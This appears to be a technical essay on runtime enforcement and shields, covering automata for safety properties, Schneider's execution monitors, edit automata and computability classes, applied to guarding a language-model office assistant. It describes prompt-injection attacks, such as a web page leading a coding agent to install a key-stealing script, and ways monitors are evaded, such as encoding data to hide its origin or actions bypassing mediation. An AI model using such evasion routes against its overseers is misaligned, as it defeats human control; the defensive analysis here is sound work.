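Kupferman and Vardi prove that double-exponential growth in the number of states is unavoidable in the worst case. In their example, a trace contains k-bit codes, and after a special signal first appears, the next code must be one that has not appeared before. If every code has already appeared, the signal itself makes the trace bad, because no new code can follow it. To recognise this, an automaton must store which of the 2^k codes have appeared, and there are 2^(2^k) possibilities. With five-bit codes,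 that is about 4.3 billion. A formula whose length n grows like k² can express the rule, so the automaton needs at least 2^(2^(c√n)) states for some constant c.

Kupferman and Vardi call an automaton tight if it accepts all the bad prefixes, and fine if it accepts at least one bad prefix of every violating trace. They suggest using fine automata for verification. A fine automaton may react late. In the example with codes, it can wait until a code actually repeats. But its size grows much more slowly than a tight automaton's. Kupferman and Lampert (2006), in *On the Construction of Fine Automata for Safety Properties*, prove that every safety formula in LTL has a nondeterministic fine automaton of exponential size.

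Kupferman and Vardi think a fine automaton gives almost all the practical benefit of a tight one. That seems right for verification, because a search that finds a violation one step late has still found it. A shield is different. Take the formula

G (¬`send` ∨ (X `read` ∧ X ¬`read`)),

which allows a message only if the next step both is and is not a read. This can never happen, so the formula is a roundabout way to ban all messages, and `send` is a bad prefix on its own. The simplest fine automaton for it accepts only one step after the `send`, when the message has already gone. Kupferman and Vardi do not expect to see such redundant formulas often. Kupferman and Lampert write, however, that in practice people do meet formulas for which the simple constructions fail. A shield's designer should therefore insist on a tight automaton, or at least check that the automaton reacts in time.

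The software can avoid the double exponential by storing only the current set from step 3, rather than the whole DFA, and updating it after each action. This takes one bit for each state of the Büchi automaton, so the memory is at most exponential in the formula's length. Kupferman and Vardi describe the same shortcut for model checking, where the search builds the sets as it goes.

### Combining several rules

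Companies usually have more than one rule. Suppose the company also allows at most two messages per run. The automaton for this new rule has four states: zero, one or two messages so far, and Bad. To enforce both rules, we can build a product automaton, whose states are pairs with one state from each automaton. Each symbol updates both states in the pair, and the pair is bad if either state is Bad.

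This gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. We can merge all the bad ones into a single state, which leaves 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. In general, rules with k₁, k₂, …, k_r states, each including one Bad state, need at most

(k₁ − 1)(k₂ − 1) ⋯ (k_r − 1) + 1

states together. Ten rules of three states each need up to 1,025. The software can avoid even that table by running the ten automata side by side and storing ten current states.

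Running the rules' automata side by side can miss a violation if the rules conflict. For example, one rule might require a clearance immediately after each read, while another forbids clearances altogether. Neither automaton flags a `read`, because it is not a bad prefix for either rule alone. But every possible next step breaks one of the rules, so `read` is a bad prefix for the two combined.

To repair this, the designer marks as bad any state whose transitions all lead to bad states, and repeats until nothing changes. The assistant's two original rules don't need this repair, since `other` is always allowed. For larger rule sets the check seems well worth doing, because without it a shield can let the agent reach a state where no action is permitted.

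### What regular rules cannot express

Some safety properties are not regular. Katoen's example is a vending machine that must never dispense more drinks in total than it has received coins. The earlier rule that each clearance allows one message has the same form. It is a safety property, with `clear send send` as a bad prefix, but it is not regular because no finite automaton can compare two counts that grow without limit.

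The earlier remedy was to cap the number of unused clearances. With a cap of c, the automaton needs at least c + 2 states, because a balance of j unused clearances allows j further messages and no lower balance does. The memory needed to record the current state grows much more slowly than the cap. A cap of one million requires 1,000,002 states, but 20 bits are enough to record which one the automaton is in.

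The cap also changes the rule slightly. If the automaton discards clearances above the cap, it will reject c + 1 clearances followed by c + 1 messages, which the original rule allows. It never allows a sequence that the original rule forbids. Tracking a separate balance for each of r recipients takes (c + 1)^r + 1 states. For ten recipients and a cap of ten, this is about 26 billion states, though ten small counters hold the same information.

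Rules that depend on names can also require too many states. Suppose the assistant may write only to people who have written to it first. With n possible correspondents, the automaton must track which of them have written, so it needs 2^n + 1 states, or just over a million for 20 people. If the number of correspondents is unlimited, no finite automaton is enough, for the same reason as with unlimited counts. Two different sets of people would have to lead to the same state, and the automaton would then be wrong about a message to someone in only one of the sets. Automata with counters or registers can handle such rules, though some questions about them become undecidable.

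Extra memory does not help with information flow. Suppose a salary file contains either a high or a low figure, and after reading it the assistant announces a meeting at three or at four. If it always picks the time by flipping a fair coin, the announcement reveals nothing about the salary. If it picks three for a high salary and four for a low one, anyone who knows this can infer the salary from the announcement. But every trace of the second assistant is also a possible trace of the first, so a set of allowed traces cannot permit the first assistant and rule out the second. Ruling out the leak takes a requirement on how several runs compare, which computer scientists call a hyperproperty.

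The company's rule is a crude substitute for an information-flow requirement. If the assistant sends nothing between reading a file and the next clearance, no message can carry uncleared file contents to an outsider. But the rule also blocks messages unrelated to the file, including the announcement whose time came from a coin flip.

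## Automata that block the next unsafe action

The automaton for the company's rule recognises `read send` as a violation. To prevent the violation, software has to check the automaton before the message leaves. In 2000 Schneider worked out which specifications such software can enforce and how to build it.

### What an execution monitor can enforce

Schneider studied a class of mechanisms that he called EM, for execution monitoring. An EM mechanism observes a program's steps just before they happen and terminates the program if the next step would break the specification. It has no information except the steps of the current run. The class includes firewalls and the access checks inside operating systems, but not compilers and theorem provers, because they examine a program's code to learn about runs that have not happened.

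Schneider derives three conditions from this. Let P be the set of allowed traces, now including finite ones, since a run may stop at any point.

1. A policy meets the specification exactly when each of its traces, taken alone, is in P. The mechanism sees one run and has no other runs to compare it with.
2. If a finite trace τ is outside P, every continuation of τ is outside P too. The program might stop right after τ, so the mechanism has to reject τ when it appears and cannot wait for a better ending.
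3. If a trace σ is outside P, some finite prefix of σ is outside P. Otherwise the mechanism would never have a moment at which to reject σ.

These conditions make P a safety property. By condition 3, any violating trace has a finite prefix outside P, and by condition 2, no extension of that prefix is in P, so it is a bad prefix. Schneider concludes that no EM mechanism can enforce a specification that is not a safety property. The converse is false, because his limit on waiting times in seconds is a safety property that no EM mechanism can enforce.

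One of his examples shows how much this leaves out. Once a customer pays, the only action the seller is allowed to take is to serve that customer. This rule is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it. But the seller can also comply by taking the money and shutting down. The stronger rule that paying customers always get served is not a safety property.

Schneider calls the automata that drive these mechanisms security automata. The one for "no Send after FileRead" has two states. The start state allows every step, and a `FileRead` leads to the second state. The second state has a transition for every step except `Send`, so the mechanism terminates the program if it attempts a `Send` there. Unlike Schneider's automaton, the company's has an explicit Bad state in place of the missing transition, and `clear` leads from Tainted back to Clean.

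Current designs for language-model agents use much the same automaton. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) deals with attackers who plant instructions in text an agent will read. The state of its "capability monitor" is the set of tools the agent may still use. Reading an untrusted source removes certain tools, and trusted input can add tools. For the office assistant, the set {`read`, `send`} would correspond to Clean and {`read`} to Tainted.

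### The enforcement loop

A shield for any regular safety property can run the following loop, where δ is the transition function of the DFA for the bad prefixes:

1. Set the current state q to the start state.
2. Wait for the next proposed action a.
3. Look up q′ = δ(q, a).
4. If q′ is not Bad, execute a and set q to q′.
5. If q′ is Bad, refuse a, tell the agent, and leave q as it is.
6. Go back to step 2.

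Suppose the office assistant's shield receives `other`, `read`, `send`, `clear` and `send`, in that order.

| Input | State before | δ gives | Shield's response | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `other` | Clean | Clean | Execute | Clean |
| `read` | Clean | Tainted | Execute | Tainted |
| `send` | Tainted | Bad | Refuse | Tainted |
| `clear` | Tainted | Clean | Accept | Clean |
| `send` | Clean | Clean | Execute | Clean |

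The shield blocks only the first `send`, and the executed trace is `other read clear send`. The review system issues the `clear`, but the shield processes it with the same table because it changes what the assistant may do next.

Schneider's mechanism would have terminated the assistant at the third input. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues describe a less strict arrangement in which the program asks permission for each action and tries another if refused. Schneider also considered this, and found that letting a mechanism choose between terminating and notifying the program does not enlarge the set of enforceable specifications. Requiring it always to notify would shrink the set, because under some safety properties a program can reach a point where no next step is acceptable and it has to stop.

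### Why the loop is sound and transparent

Write δ\*(w) for the state the automaton reaches after reading the trace w.

**Soundness.** Let w be the trace executed so far. At every moment, q = δ\*(w) and q is not Bad. This is true at the start, when w is empty. The shield executes an action a only if δ(q, a) is not Bad, and then w becomes wa and q becomes δ(q, a). Refusing an action changes neither w nor q. Since the automaton reaches Bad on every bad prefix, w is never a bad prefix. An infinite run also complies, because every violation of a safety property begins with a bad prefix, and each finite prefix of the run was w at some moment.

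The shield is **transparent**, meaning that if the proposals a₁, a₂, a₃, … form a compliant trace, it executes all of them unchanged and in order. The proof is by induction. Suppose the shield has executed the first i − 1 proposals. The next state it looks up is δ\*(a₁…aᵢ). The automaton reaches Bad only on bad prefixes, and a compliant trace has none, so the shield executes aᵢ.

The soundness proof assumes that the automaton is tight, meaning that it recognises each bad prefix as soon as the prefix is complete, and that its start state is not Bad. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, show that the start-state condition excludes only one computable safety property, the one that forbids every run, including a run in which nothing happens.

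Neither proof depends on how the policy works. The proposals could come from a three-state chart, a language model, an attacker, or a program that simulates an arbitrary Turing machine and proposes `read send` if the machine halts. No general checker can decide in advance whether the machine will halt, but the shield would execute the `read` if it ever came and then refuse the `send`. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues prove more generally that if everything an enforcer lets out complies at every step, whatever the input, then any system attached to it complies. They also prove the converse, that an enforcer without this property fails on at least one system.

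### Time and memory

Each decision takes one lookup in a table with an entry for each pair of state and symbol. The table for the company's rule has twelve entries. A shield with k states needs about log₂ k bits to store the current state. The office assistant's shield never enters Bad, so between actions it needs only one bit to record whether the state is Clean or Tainted.

Intercepting actions usually adds more overhead than judging them. Schneider notes that if every change in a program's memory counts as a symbol, the mechanism has to run at every machine instruction. Interception adds little overhead where the program already has to call the operating system, for example to open a file. He also suggests not forwarding symbols that would leave the automaton's state unchanged. The company's shield could skip every `other`, but an attacker who corrupted the filter could hide a `send` among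 the skipped steps.

Another way to save time is to write the automaton into the program. Schneider describes two prototypes, for Intel machine code and for Java, that insert checks before the relevant instructions and keep the automaton's state in variables that only the inserted code can access. Each prototype then simplifies every check for its location and deletes any that can never matter there.

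Blocking unsafe actions adds little delay for language-model agents. Dantas and colleagues report that rule-based blocking takes milliseconds per rule. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1.9 milliseconds of added delay per file operation and 1.2 per network request, which is negligible compared with the time the model takes to produce its next step.

### Getting every action to the shield

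The proofs are about sequences of symbols. They apply to the company's files only if Ferrando's conditions hold, so that the shield detects every relevant action in time to stop it. Doing nothing must also be safe.

Complete mediation is security engineers' term for the requirement that nothing bypasses the check. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made it one of their design principles in 1975. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a page of excerpts, gives their wording: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

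Without complete mediation, even a correct automaton can be useless. In 2022 an attacker stole personal data on about a third of Australia's population from Optus, a telecommunications company. According to Hublet and colleagues, Optus had an access check, but because of a coding error, an old internet-facing interface never invoked it. In their terms, software must translate concrete actions, such as a call to a particular interface, into the abstract events that a rule mentions. The rule may have required a login before every access, but the software did not report calls to the old interface as accesses.

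A general-purpose tool makes the translation harder. One rule in *Tether* forbids the agent from uploading a file that it copied from a listed server and has not rewritten since. If the agent has separate tools for writing and copying files, the rule's author can refer to those tools directly. If the agent works through a command line, each event is a string of text, and the author can only approximate the rule because many different commands can copy a file.

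Hempel and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the check to the edge of the virtual machine in which the agent runs. Tool calls, typed commands and scripts the agent wrote all cross this edge as the same file and network operations, whereas a shield placed among the tools can check only the actions that the agent declares. Complete mediation then rests on fewer assumptions, but the virtual machine must still have no other way out, and the company that provides the model must not collude with the attacker, because the agent's exchanges with the model count as internal. It is also harder to tell at this level where data came from, and an agent can hide the origin of a file's contents by deliberately encoding them.

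The events that lift a ban need as much care as the actions the shield may refuse. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system that checks whether an approval exists and uses it up before the tool runs, but does not check the reviewer's judgement. If the office assistant's reviewer clears a salary file by mistake, the next message may leak salaries even though the executed trace complies with the safety rules.

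For the office assistant, doing nothing is safe because `other` never leads to Bad. But waiting can violate a rule with a deadline, and stopping may be dangerous for a moving car.

### Actions that the shield can see but not stop

In 2012, Basin and colleagues extended the theory by dividing the alphabet into controllable actions, which a mechanism can prevent, and only-observable actions, which it can detect but not prevent. A clock tick is only observable, and an administrator's decision to change someone's permissions is also only observable for most mechanisms.

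They compare two rules about time, for a system that produces a `tick` whenever one unit of time passes. The first rule forbids logins for at least three time units after a failure. A mechanism cannot prevent the failure or the ticks, but it can enforce the rule by counting ticks and refusing every `login` until enough have passed. The second rule requires a delivery within three time units of every request. The trace `request tick tick tick` still complies, but another `tick` would break the rule, and the mechanism cannot prevent it.

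Both rules are safety properties in the ordinary sense, so Basin and colleagues need a stricter test. They prove that a specification is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions:

- every violating trace has a bad prefix that ends in a controllable action;
- an algorithm can decide whether a finite trace can still be continued into an allowed one;
- the empty trace is allowed.

Unlike Schneider's conditions, these are sufficient as well as necessary. For a regular specification, the required algorithm always exists because a DFA can implement it. If the designer has already marked as Bad every state from which compliance is impossible, the remaining check is that no only-observable action leads into Bad from any other state.

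A shield can enforce the company's rule exactly because only `send` leads from Tainted to Bad, and the shield can refuse a `send`. It can only observe `clear`, and the same may be true of `read` if the mail system shows the assistant incoming messages without being asked, but neither event leads to Bad. If the company required clearance within three hours of every read, a `tick` would lead to Bad, and no shield of this kind could enforce the rule exactly. Refusing all reads would be sound but would block runs in which the reviewer would have answered in time.

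The check is harder for some other forms of specification. Basin and colleagues show that it is PSPACE-complete for nondeterministic finite automata, so an algorithm can do it with a polynomial amount of memory but may need exponential time. For pushdown automata, which use a stack, the check is undecidable, so there is no general method to determine whether a shield can enforce the rules, even if every action is controllable.

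### Suppressing, inserting and delaying actions

The loop either executes an action at once or refuses it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, ask what a mechanism could enforce if it could also change the sequence of actions. They define four kinds:

- A truncation automaton can only terminate the program, like Schneider's mechanism.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue.
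- An insertion automaton can add actions of its own, or terminate the program.
- An edit automaton can do all of these things. It can therefore delay an action, by dropping it and inserting it later.

If a mechanism must let each action of a compliant program through before the next arrives, it can enforce only safety properties, even with the extra powers. Suppose that a finite trace σ violates the specification but a longer trace σ′, which begins with σ, complies. Once the program has proposed σ, the mechanism must have changed something, because its output has to comply. But if the program goes on to complete σ′, the mechanism must have let all of σ through unchanged. It cannot have done both, so a specification that it can enforce has no such σ and is therefore a safety property.

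Dropping actions is still useful for safety properties, because the program can carry on. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (Aceto, Cassar and colleagues, 2018) considers a server that must not accept a second request before answering the first. The suppression mechanism drops the extra request and lets the server continue. The paper also gives an algorithm that produces a correct suppression mechanism from any safety rule written in a certain fragment of logic.

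The powers do matter if the mechanism may hold actions back. Ligatti and colleagues use the example of a market where a customer who takes n apples must pay for n apples, before or after taking them. The trace `take(5)` is a violation if the customer leaves at that point, but `take(5) pay(5)` is fine, so this is not a safety property. Their edit automaton works as follows:

- If the customer takes five apples, the automaton holds the action back. If the next action is `pay(5)`, it releases `take(5) pay(5)` together. If the next action is anything else, it issues a warning and cancels the purchase.
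- If the customer pays for five apples first, it holds the payment back and lets the customer browse. When `take(5)` arrives, it releases both actions.

Neither dropping nor inserting actions is enough alone. A suppression automaton cannot let `take(5)` through, because the customer may never pay. It cannot drop the action either, because the customer may pay next and the automaton cannot put the action back into the trace. An insertion automaton has no correct response to `pay(5)`. Letting it through would be wrong if the customer takes nothing, and adding a `take(5)` would be wrong if the customer is about to take the apples anyway.

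The same method works for any computable property of finite runs that allows the empty run. The automaton holds back actions until the run so far complies, releases them, and starts holding again. In their 2005 paper, Ligatti and colleagues extend the method to what they call infinite renewal properties, where an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes comply. These include every safety property, as well as the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit.

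The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens is not a renewal property if there are at least two files. A program can open the second file before closing the first, reopen the first before closing the second, and so on forever. It eventually closes every file, but at least one file is always open after the start, so the automaton would never release anything.

The company's stricter rule, under which every read must eventually get clearance, is a renewal property if we count a finite trace as compliant when no read is waiting. In theory, an edit automaton can enforce it by holding each `read` back until the `clear` arrives. In practice this fails, because the assistant needs the file's contents to continue and the reviewer has nothing to check until the assistant has read something. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that, similarly, a mechanism cannot pretend to send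 an e-mail, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Hublet, Lima and colleagues, in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, call the ability to hold actions back in this way unrealistic.

That seems too harsh, because some actions can wait. Hempel and colleagues apply file changes to a copy that only the agent sees, so the agent can keep working while the real files stay unchanged. If the agent needs only an acknowledgement of a network request, their system holds the request and returns a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the actual answer, the system must decide at once whether to allow the request. In their example, instructions on a web page lead a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits code. The system holds back the installation. When the agent next commits, the script tries to send out a private key. A fixed rule blocks this, and the attempt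 is good evidence for discarding the script.

However, a language model or a person usually decides whether to release a held action. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that no action takes effect outside the virtual machine before its release, but not that the decision to release it is correct.

Inserting actions can help enforce deadlines. In an example from Hublet and colleagues, a social network must delete a user's data by the next clock tick after the user asks. If the tick is due and the data has not been deleted, the mechanism deletes it before the tick, so it doesn't have to stop the clock. EnfGuard, the tool presented in *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, keeps a list of such obligations and acts when a deadline is about to pass. In tests, its maximum rate was between 1,000 and 10,000 events a second, depending on the rules.

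An inserted sequence can itself cause a temporary violation. If the mechanism releases `take(5) pay(5)` as two separate steps, the customer briefly has apples without having paid, and a crash at that moment would make the violation permanent. Ligatti and colleagues avoid this by assuming that both actions happen as one. A designer must also decide which actions the mechanism may insert. A shield that deletes data on a user's behalf is carrying out the user's request, but one that inserted a `clear` to meet the company's three-hour deadline would be forging the reviewer's approval.

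## What a shield can enforce that advance checking cannot

No algorithm can decide, for every possible assistant, whether it would ever break the company's rule, but the enforcement loop stops any assistant from breaking it. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006), in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, worked out which other specifications can be enforced even though no algorithm can check them in advance. They compared three ways to control an untrusted program: checking its code before it runs, monitoring it as it runs, and rewriting its code beforehand.

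### Static checks and monitors

In this model, a program is a Turing machine that also records its visible actions on a separate tape, which the enforcement mechanism can read. A specification sorts all programs into those that comply and those that don't. It is broader than a set of allowed traces because it can also depend on how a program's different runs compare.

A static check reads a program's code and accepts or rejects it in finite time. It follows directly from the definitions that static checks can enforce exactly the decidable specifications (Theorem 3.1.1). For example, "the program stops within 100 steps" is decidable because a program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time, so the checker can try every input of that length. "The program eventually stops" is not decidable. A static check can still prevent violations by accepting only programs that stop within 100 steps,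 but it then rejects compliant programs that take longer.

Their example of a specification that needs a monitor is that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads first when it starts. Cells 0 to 511 of the program's memory represent the boot sector. A program can simulate any machine and write to cell 0 if the machine halts, so a static check for this rule would decide the halting problem. A monitor only has to check each write just before it happens and intervene if the cell number is below 512.

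Schneider gave three conditions that every specification enforceable by a monitor must meet. In 2000, Viswanathan added a fourth, that an algorithm must be able to decide whether the specification allows a given finite trace. By Theorem 3.2.1, the four conditions together describe exactly the co-recursively enumerable (coRE) specifications. A specification is coRE if some procedure halts and rejects every program that violates it, and runs forever on every program that complies. In Pérez-Acle's terms, every violating program has a certificate of violation, while a compliant program may have no certificate.

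The proof has two directions:

- Suppose a specification meets the four conditions. A procedure can generate all the finite traces that a program could produce, on every input, and test each one. If the program violates the specification, the search finds a forbidden trace and halts. Otherwise it goes on forever.
- Suppose instead that such a procedure exists. A monitor can run it on the program's own code, one step of the search for each step of the program, and stop the program if the search finds a violation. (The model lets the monitor read the code.)

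Every decidable specification is coRE, but the boot-sector rule is coRE and not decidable. A monitor can also perform any static check by running it as soon as the program loads. Hamlen and colleagues still don't think monitors are always preferable, because a static check doesn't slow the program down and finds the problem before any work has started. A monitor may stop a program halfway through a job, and someone then has to undo the partial work.

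### Why this does not contradict the undecidability theorems

The static checker has to check every trace a policy could produce, while the shield only has to check one finite trace at a time, which a DFA can always do for a regular safety property.

The shield also changes the program when necessary. If S(p) is policy p running behind shield S, soundness guarantees that S(p) always complies, and transparency guarantees that S(p) behaves just like p whenever p complies. Neither guarantee establishes whether p itself complies.

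The program p complies exactly when it always behaves like S(p). Hamlen and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3.2 that if an algorithm could decide whether two programs behave alike, a static check could use this comparison to enforce everything that the shield can. But no algorithm can decide this for all programs, so the method does not work in general.

It is therefore still undecidable whether the shield will ever refuse anything, but the company doesn't need the answer to keep its files from leaking.

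### Monitors that intervene too late

Hamlen and colleagues show that Schneider and Viswanathan's class, the coRE specifications, is too large. It is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce.

A shield's intervention may itself break the rule. A monitor that can only terminate programs cannot enforce a rule that programs must never terminate, or a rule that a program must do something specific before it terminates, such as writing a log entry. Both rules are coRE.

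The other is timing. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and, after lending it, cannot take it back or stop the program from using it. The program can `release` the resource, asserting that it will never `use` it again, and the service may then lend it to another program. The rule is that this assertion must always be true.

A monitor could block a `release` whenever the program might still use the resource later, but deciding this for every program would solve the halting problem. It could instead check for a `use` after a `release`. Both tests classify the same programs as compliant, and the second is easy to run, so the rule is coRE. However, by the time the monitor detects the `use`, two programs may have the resource at once. Basin and colleagues later addressed the same difficulty by distinguishing controllable actions from those that are only observable.

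The monitor in the second half of the proof of Theorem 3.2.1 also has this weakness. If a program writes to the boot sector on its third step, but the search through its code takes a thousand steps to detect that the program can do so, the monitor stops the program long after the write.

Hamlen and colleagues exclude such cases by rewriting programs. A rewriter is an algorithm R that converts any program p into a program R(p) and is both sound and transparent. Soundness here means that R(p) always complies, and transparency means that R(p) behaves like p if p already complied. The designer chooses what counts as behaving alike, and that definition should ignore the extra steps that the inserted checks take.

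They propose that monitors can properly enforce the specifications that are both coRE and enforceable by a rewriter. Given a suitable definition of behaving alike, they prove that a monitor for any specification in this class can block every violation in time without disturbing any compliant program. The boot-sector rule belongs to the class because a rewriter can insert a check before each step. The company's rule also belongs because a rewriter can build the whole enforcement loop into the assistant's code.

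### What rewriting adds

Rewriters can also enforce some specifications that no monitor can. Suppose a directory contains a file whose existence is secret, and untrusted programs can request a list of the directory's contents. A program complies if it behaves exactly as it would without the file. This rule compares two runs, so no set of allowed traces can express it, and it is not coRE. A monitor that ran two copies of the program, one with the file and one without, might have to wait forever for one copy to catch up, because two runs can be equivalent without matching step for step.

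A rewriter replaces the listing operation with one that leaves out the secret file. This stops a program from reacting to the file and doesn't change the behaviour of a program that would have ignored it, so the rewriter never has to determine which kind of program it has.

The same method would stop the assistant in the earlier example from revealing a salary through the time of a meeting. The company could remove the salary file from everything the assistant can list or read. This works only if the assistant doesn't need the file for its job.

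| Specification | Static check | Monitor | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never writes to the boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| Behaves as if the secret file were absent | No | No | Yes |
| Halts on at least one input | No | No | No |

The last row shows that rewriting has limits too. Given any program p, we can build a program p′ that reads a number i and an input x, runs p on x for i steps, and halts only if p has halted by then. A rewriter would have to convert p′ into a program that halts on some pair of i and x, and we could find such a pair by searching. If p halts on that x within i steps, p complies. If it doesn't, the rewriter has changed the behaviour of p′, so p′ did not comply and p halts on no input. The rewriter would therefore let us decide whether p halts on at least one input, which is undecidable.

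### Whether undecidability is a good reason to use a shield

People often cite Rice's theorem in arguments about how to govern AI agents. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), for example, applies it to the property "This agent stays within its refund limit". It treats the gap between the guarantees governance systems offer and those they can prove as a mathematical consequence rather than an engineering shortcoming. Melo and colleagues use the theorem to argue against trying to align arbitrary systems after they are built, and recommend filtering outputs as a practical alternative to verification.

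A property that is undecidable over a class of programs may still be provable for one program in it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre in Cambridge, made this objection to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers study particular programs and can write them in ways that make proofs easier. They could also design an AI system that does not run arbitrary subroutines.

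Suppose an agent's code adds up the refunds so far and refuses any payment that would push the total over the limit. If every payment goes through that code, an engineer can verify the refund rule from a few lines, however complicated the rest of the agent is. The proof is easy because those lines act as a shield. Verification and shielding can therefore work together, since a shield sometimes makes a program verifiable.

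*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also combines shielding with advance checking, in this case for trained neural networks. The researchers tested five trained controllers with and without a shield. The shield prevented every collision, but it ran at every time step and added a lot of computation, even though in most cases it never overrode the controller. They therefore used offline verification to call the shield less often, while keeping the guarantee for all inputs.

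A language-model assistant is much larger than such controllers, and its behaviour depends on prompts and files that may change every day. These practical obstacles to a proof seem a better reason for using a shield than undecidability. A proof about one assistant may no longer apply once the company changes the model or the prompt. The soundness proof for the enforcement loop covers every policy, so the company never has to redo it for a new assistant.

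### Conservative checkers

A gatekeeper who screens programs in advance may not need a correct verdict on all of them. Let P be the set of compliant programs, and let O be the ones that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit. Pérez-Acle calls a set A a separator if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A separator is a set that contains every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that breaks the rule. By his Theorem 4, a gatekeeper that meets both demands and always reaches a verdict exists exactly when some separator is decidable. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, it is enough that some separator has a certificate of membership for each of its members. This holds because the programs that a successful gatekeeper admits form a separator, and a procedure for a separator can serve as a gatekeeper.

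If the gatekeeper must admit every compliant program, then O = P and the question is undecidable again. But the company might only need to admit assistants that follow a fixed chart, like the three-state one. Its separator could then be the set of all finite charts that pass the search through pairs of chart and rule states. An algorithm can decide membership in this set, which contains no unsafe assistants. The set excludes safe assistants of other kinds, but that does no harm if the company has no use for them.

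The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel is a conservative checker of this kind, and its errors create work for developers. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example in which a program writes two blocks of data into an 800-byte buffer. The first block is u bytes long, where u is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it never ends after byte 800. The verifier records the second block's start and length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800, and loses the connection between them. It therefore concludes that the block might end at byte 1,600 and rejects the program.

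*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) reports on 72 changes that developers of popular eBPF projects made because of problems with the verifier. The original program was safe in every case. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to split a large program into smaller ones. The developers of one system, which speeds up a data cache, had to split their code into seven programs.

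Proof-carrying code can recover many of the rejected programs. Hao Sun's kernel patch proposal *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (2025) describes a system that keeps the existing verifier and asks for a proof only when the verifier gets stuck. The kernel then writes down the condition that would make the program unsafe. For the buffer example, it amounts to

0 ≤ u ≤ 800 and u + (800 − u) > 800.

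An ordinary program outside the kernel tries to prove that no value of u satisfies this condition, and the kernel checks the proof. For this example the proof takes 33 steps and 852 bytes. Finding proofs may require a solver with over 500,000 lines of code, but the kernel only has to trust the checker, which has about 5,000. With this addition, 403 of 512 previously rejected programs passed, and the checker validated even the largest proofs, up to 8.4 megabytes, in about three seconds.

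Some safe programs will still fail the check, because no certificate scheme can cover every safe program. But if enough useful programs pass, advance checking may be all an engineer needs, even for an undecidable rule.

### What advance checking costs

Computing time is another argument for enforcement. Suppose the company only cares about the first T steps of a run whose input it already knows. It can run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and block the forbidden action if the program attempts it. This takes a number of steps proportional to T. Pérez-Acle's Corollary 4.2, which follows from his lower bound for checkers with a time limit, shows that in the worst case a pre-check that is always right takes about as long as the sandbox run. A pre-check that is faster on every program must therefore make mistakes or leave some programs undecided.

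In the sandbox, the program also gets its work done during those steps, whereas a pre-check only produces a verdict. But the corollary compares the worst-case computation for a single run. The eBPF verifier checks a program for all inputs at once, and the program can then run millions of times without another check. For small programs that run very often, a conservative checker may need much less computation than a monitor. An assistant that makes a few tool calls a minute gains little from avoiding the monitor's overhead.

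### What a shield leaves unknown

The first time a shield refuses an action in a run, it proves that the policy is unsafe on its own. The shield has changed nothing before then, so without it the action would have gone ahead and broken the rule. A run with no refusals doesn't show that the policy is safe on its own. The search that defines the coRE specifications has the same limit, since it can find a violation but can't confirm that none exists.

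A policy trained with a shield can even perform worse without it than a policy trained with no shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes agents trained to play a version of the video game Snake against an opponent. One was a reckless agent, whose rewards encouraged it to cut the other snake off. During training, every version with a shield earned more reward than the version without one. But when each trained policy played 1,000 games with no shield, the one trained without a shield did best, even though some of the shielded versions had lost 100 points for every blocked action during training. When all of the policies played with a shield, they did about equally well.

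*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports a similar problem. Agents relied too much on the shield, and when it was suddenly removed, they had to learn to avoid some unsafe actions themselves. The researchers recommend phasing the shield out by applying it with a probability that falls over time. This lets the agent experience some consequences of unsafe actions, so the method suits only settings where those actions are not too harmful.

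Both results concern agents that were still learning. A language model with fixed weights will not learn to act less safely behind a shield, though it could if a developer later trained it on the shielded runs. In either case, an agent's clean record behind a shield is not enough reason to remove the shield.

Soundness and transparency also don't guarantee that the task gets done. If the office assistant reads a file while the reviewer is on holiday, the shield will refuse every message until the reviewer returns. No rule is broken, but the customer waiting for a reply doesn't get one. How often shields prevent language-model agents from finishing their tasks has to be measured. The theory cannot predict it, partly because no algorithm can determine in general whether a shield will ever intervene.

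These limits matter less to a company that only wants to prevent certain effects than to one that wants to know whether its assistant is trustworthy. The second company still needs testing or a proof about the policy itself, because it might plan to use the assistant somewhere without a shield, or care about behaviour that its rules don't mention.

### Proving that the shield is correct

A shield is useful only if it works, and even small, carefully designed security software often has bugs. Sun reported that automated tools had found no memory errors in his proof checker for the Linux kernel. Cai and colleagues later found 13 bugs in it while trying to describe it formally. Some of its rules for simplifying formulas were wrong, and in some proof steps it accepted the conclusion without checking it. Other bugs let it read or write memory out of bounds. The researchers showed that an attacker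 could forge a proof and get the kernel to accept an unsafe program.

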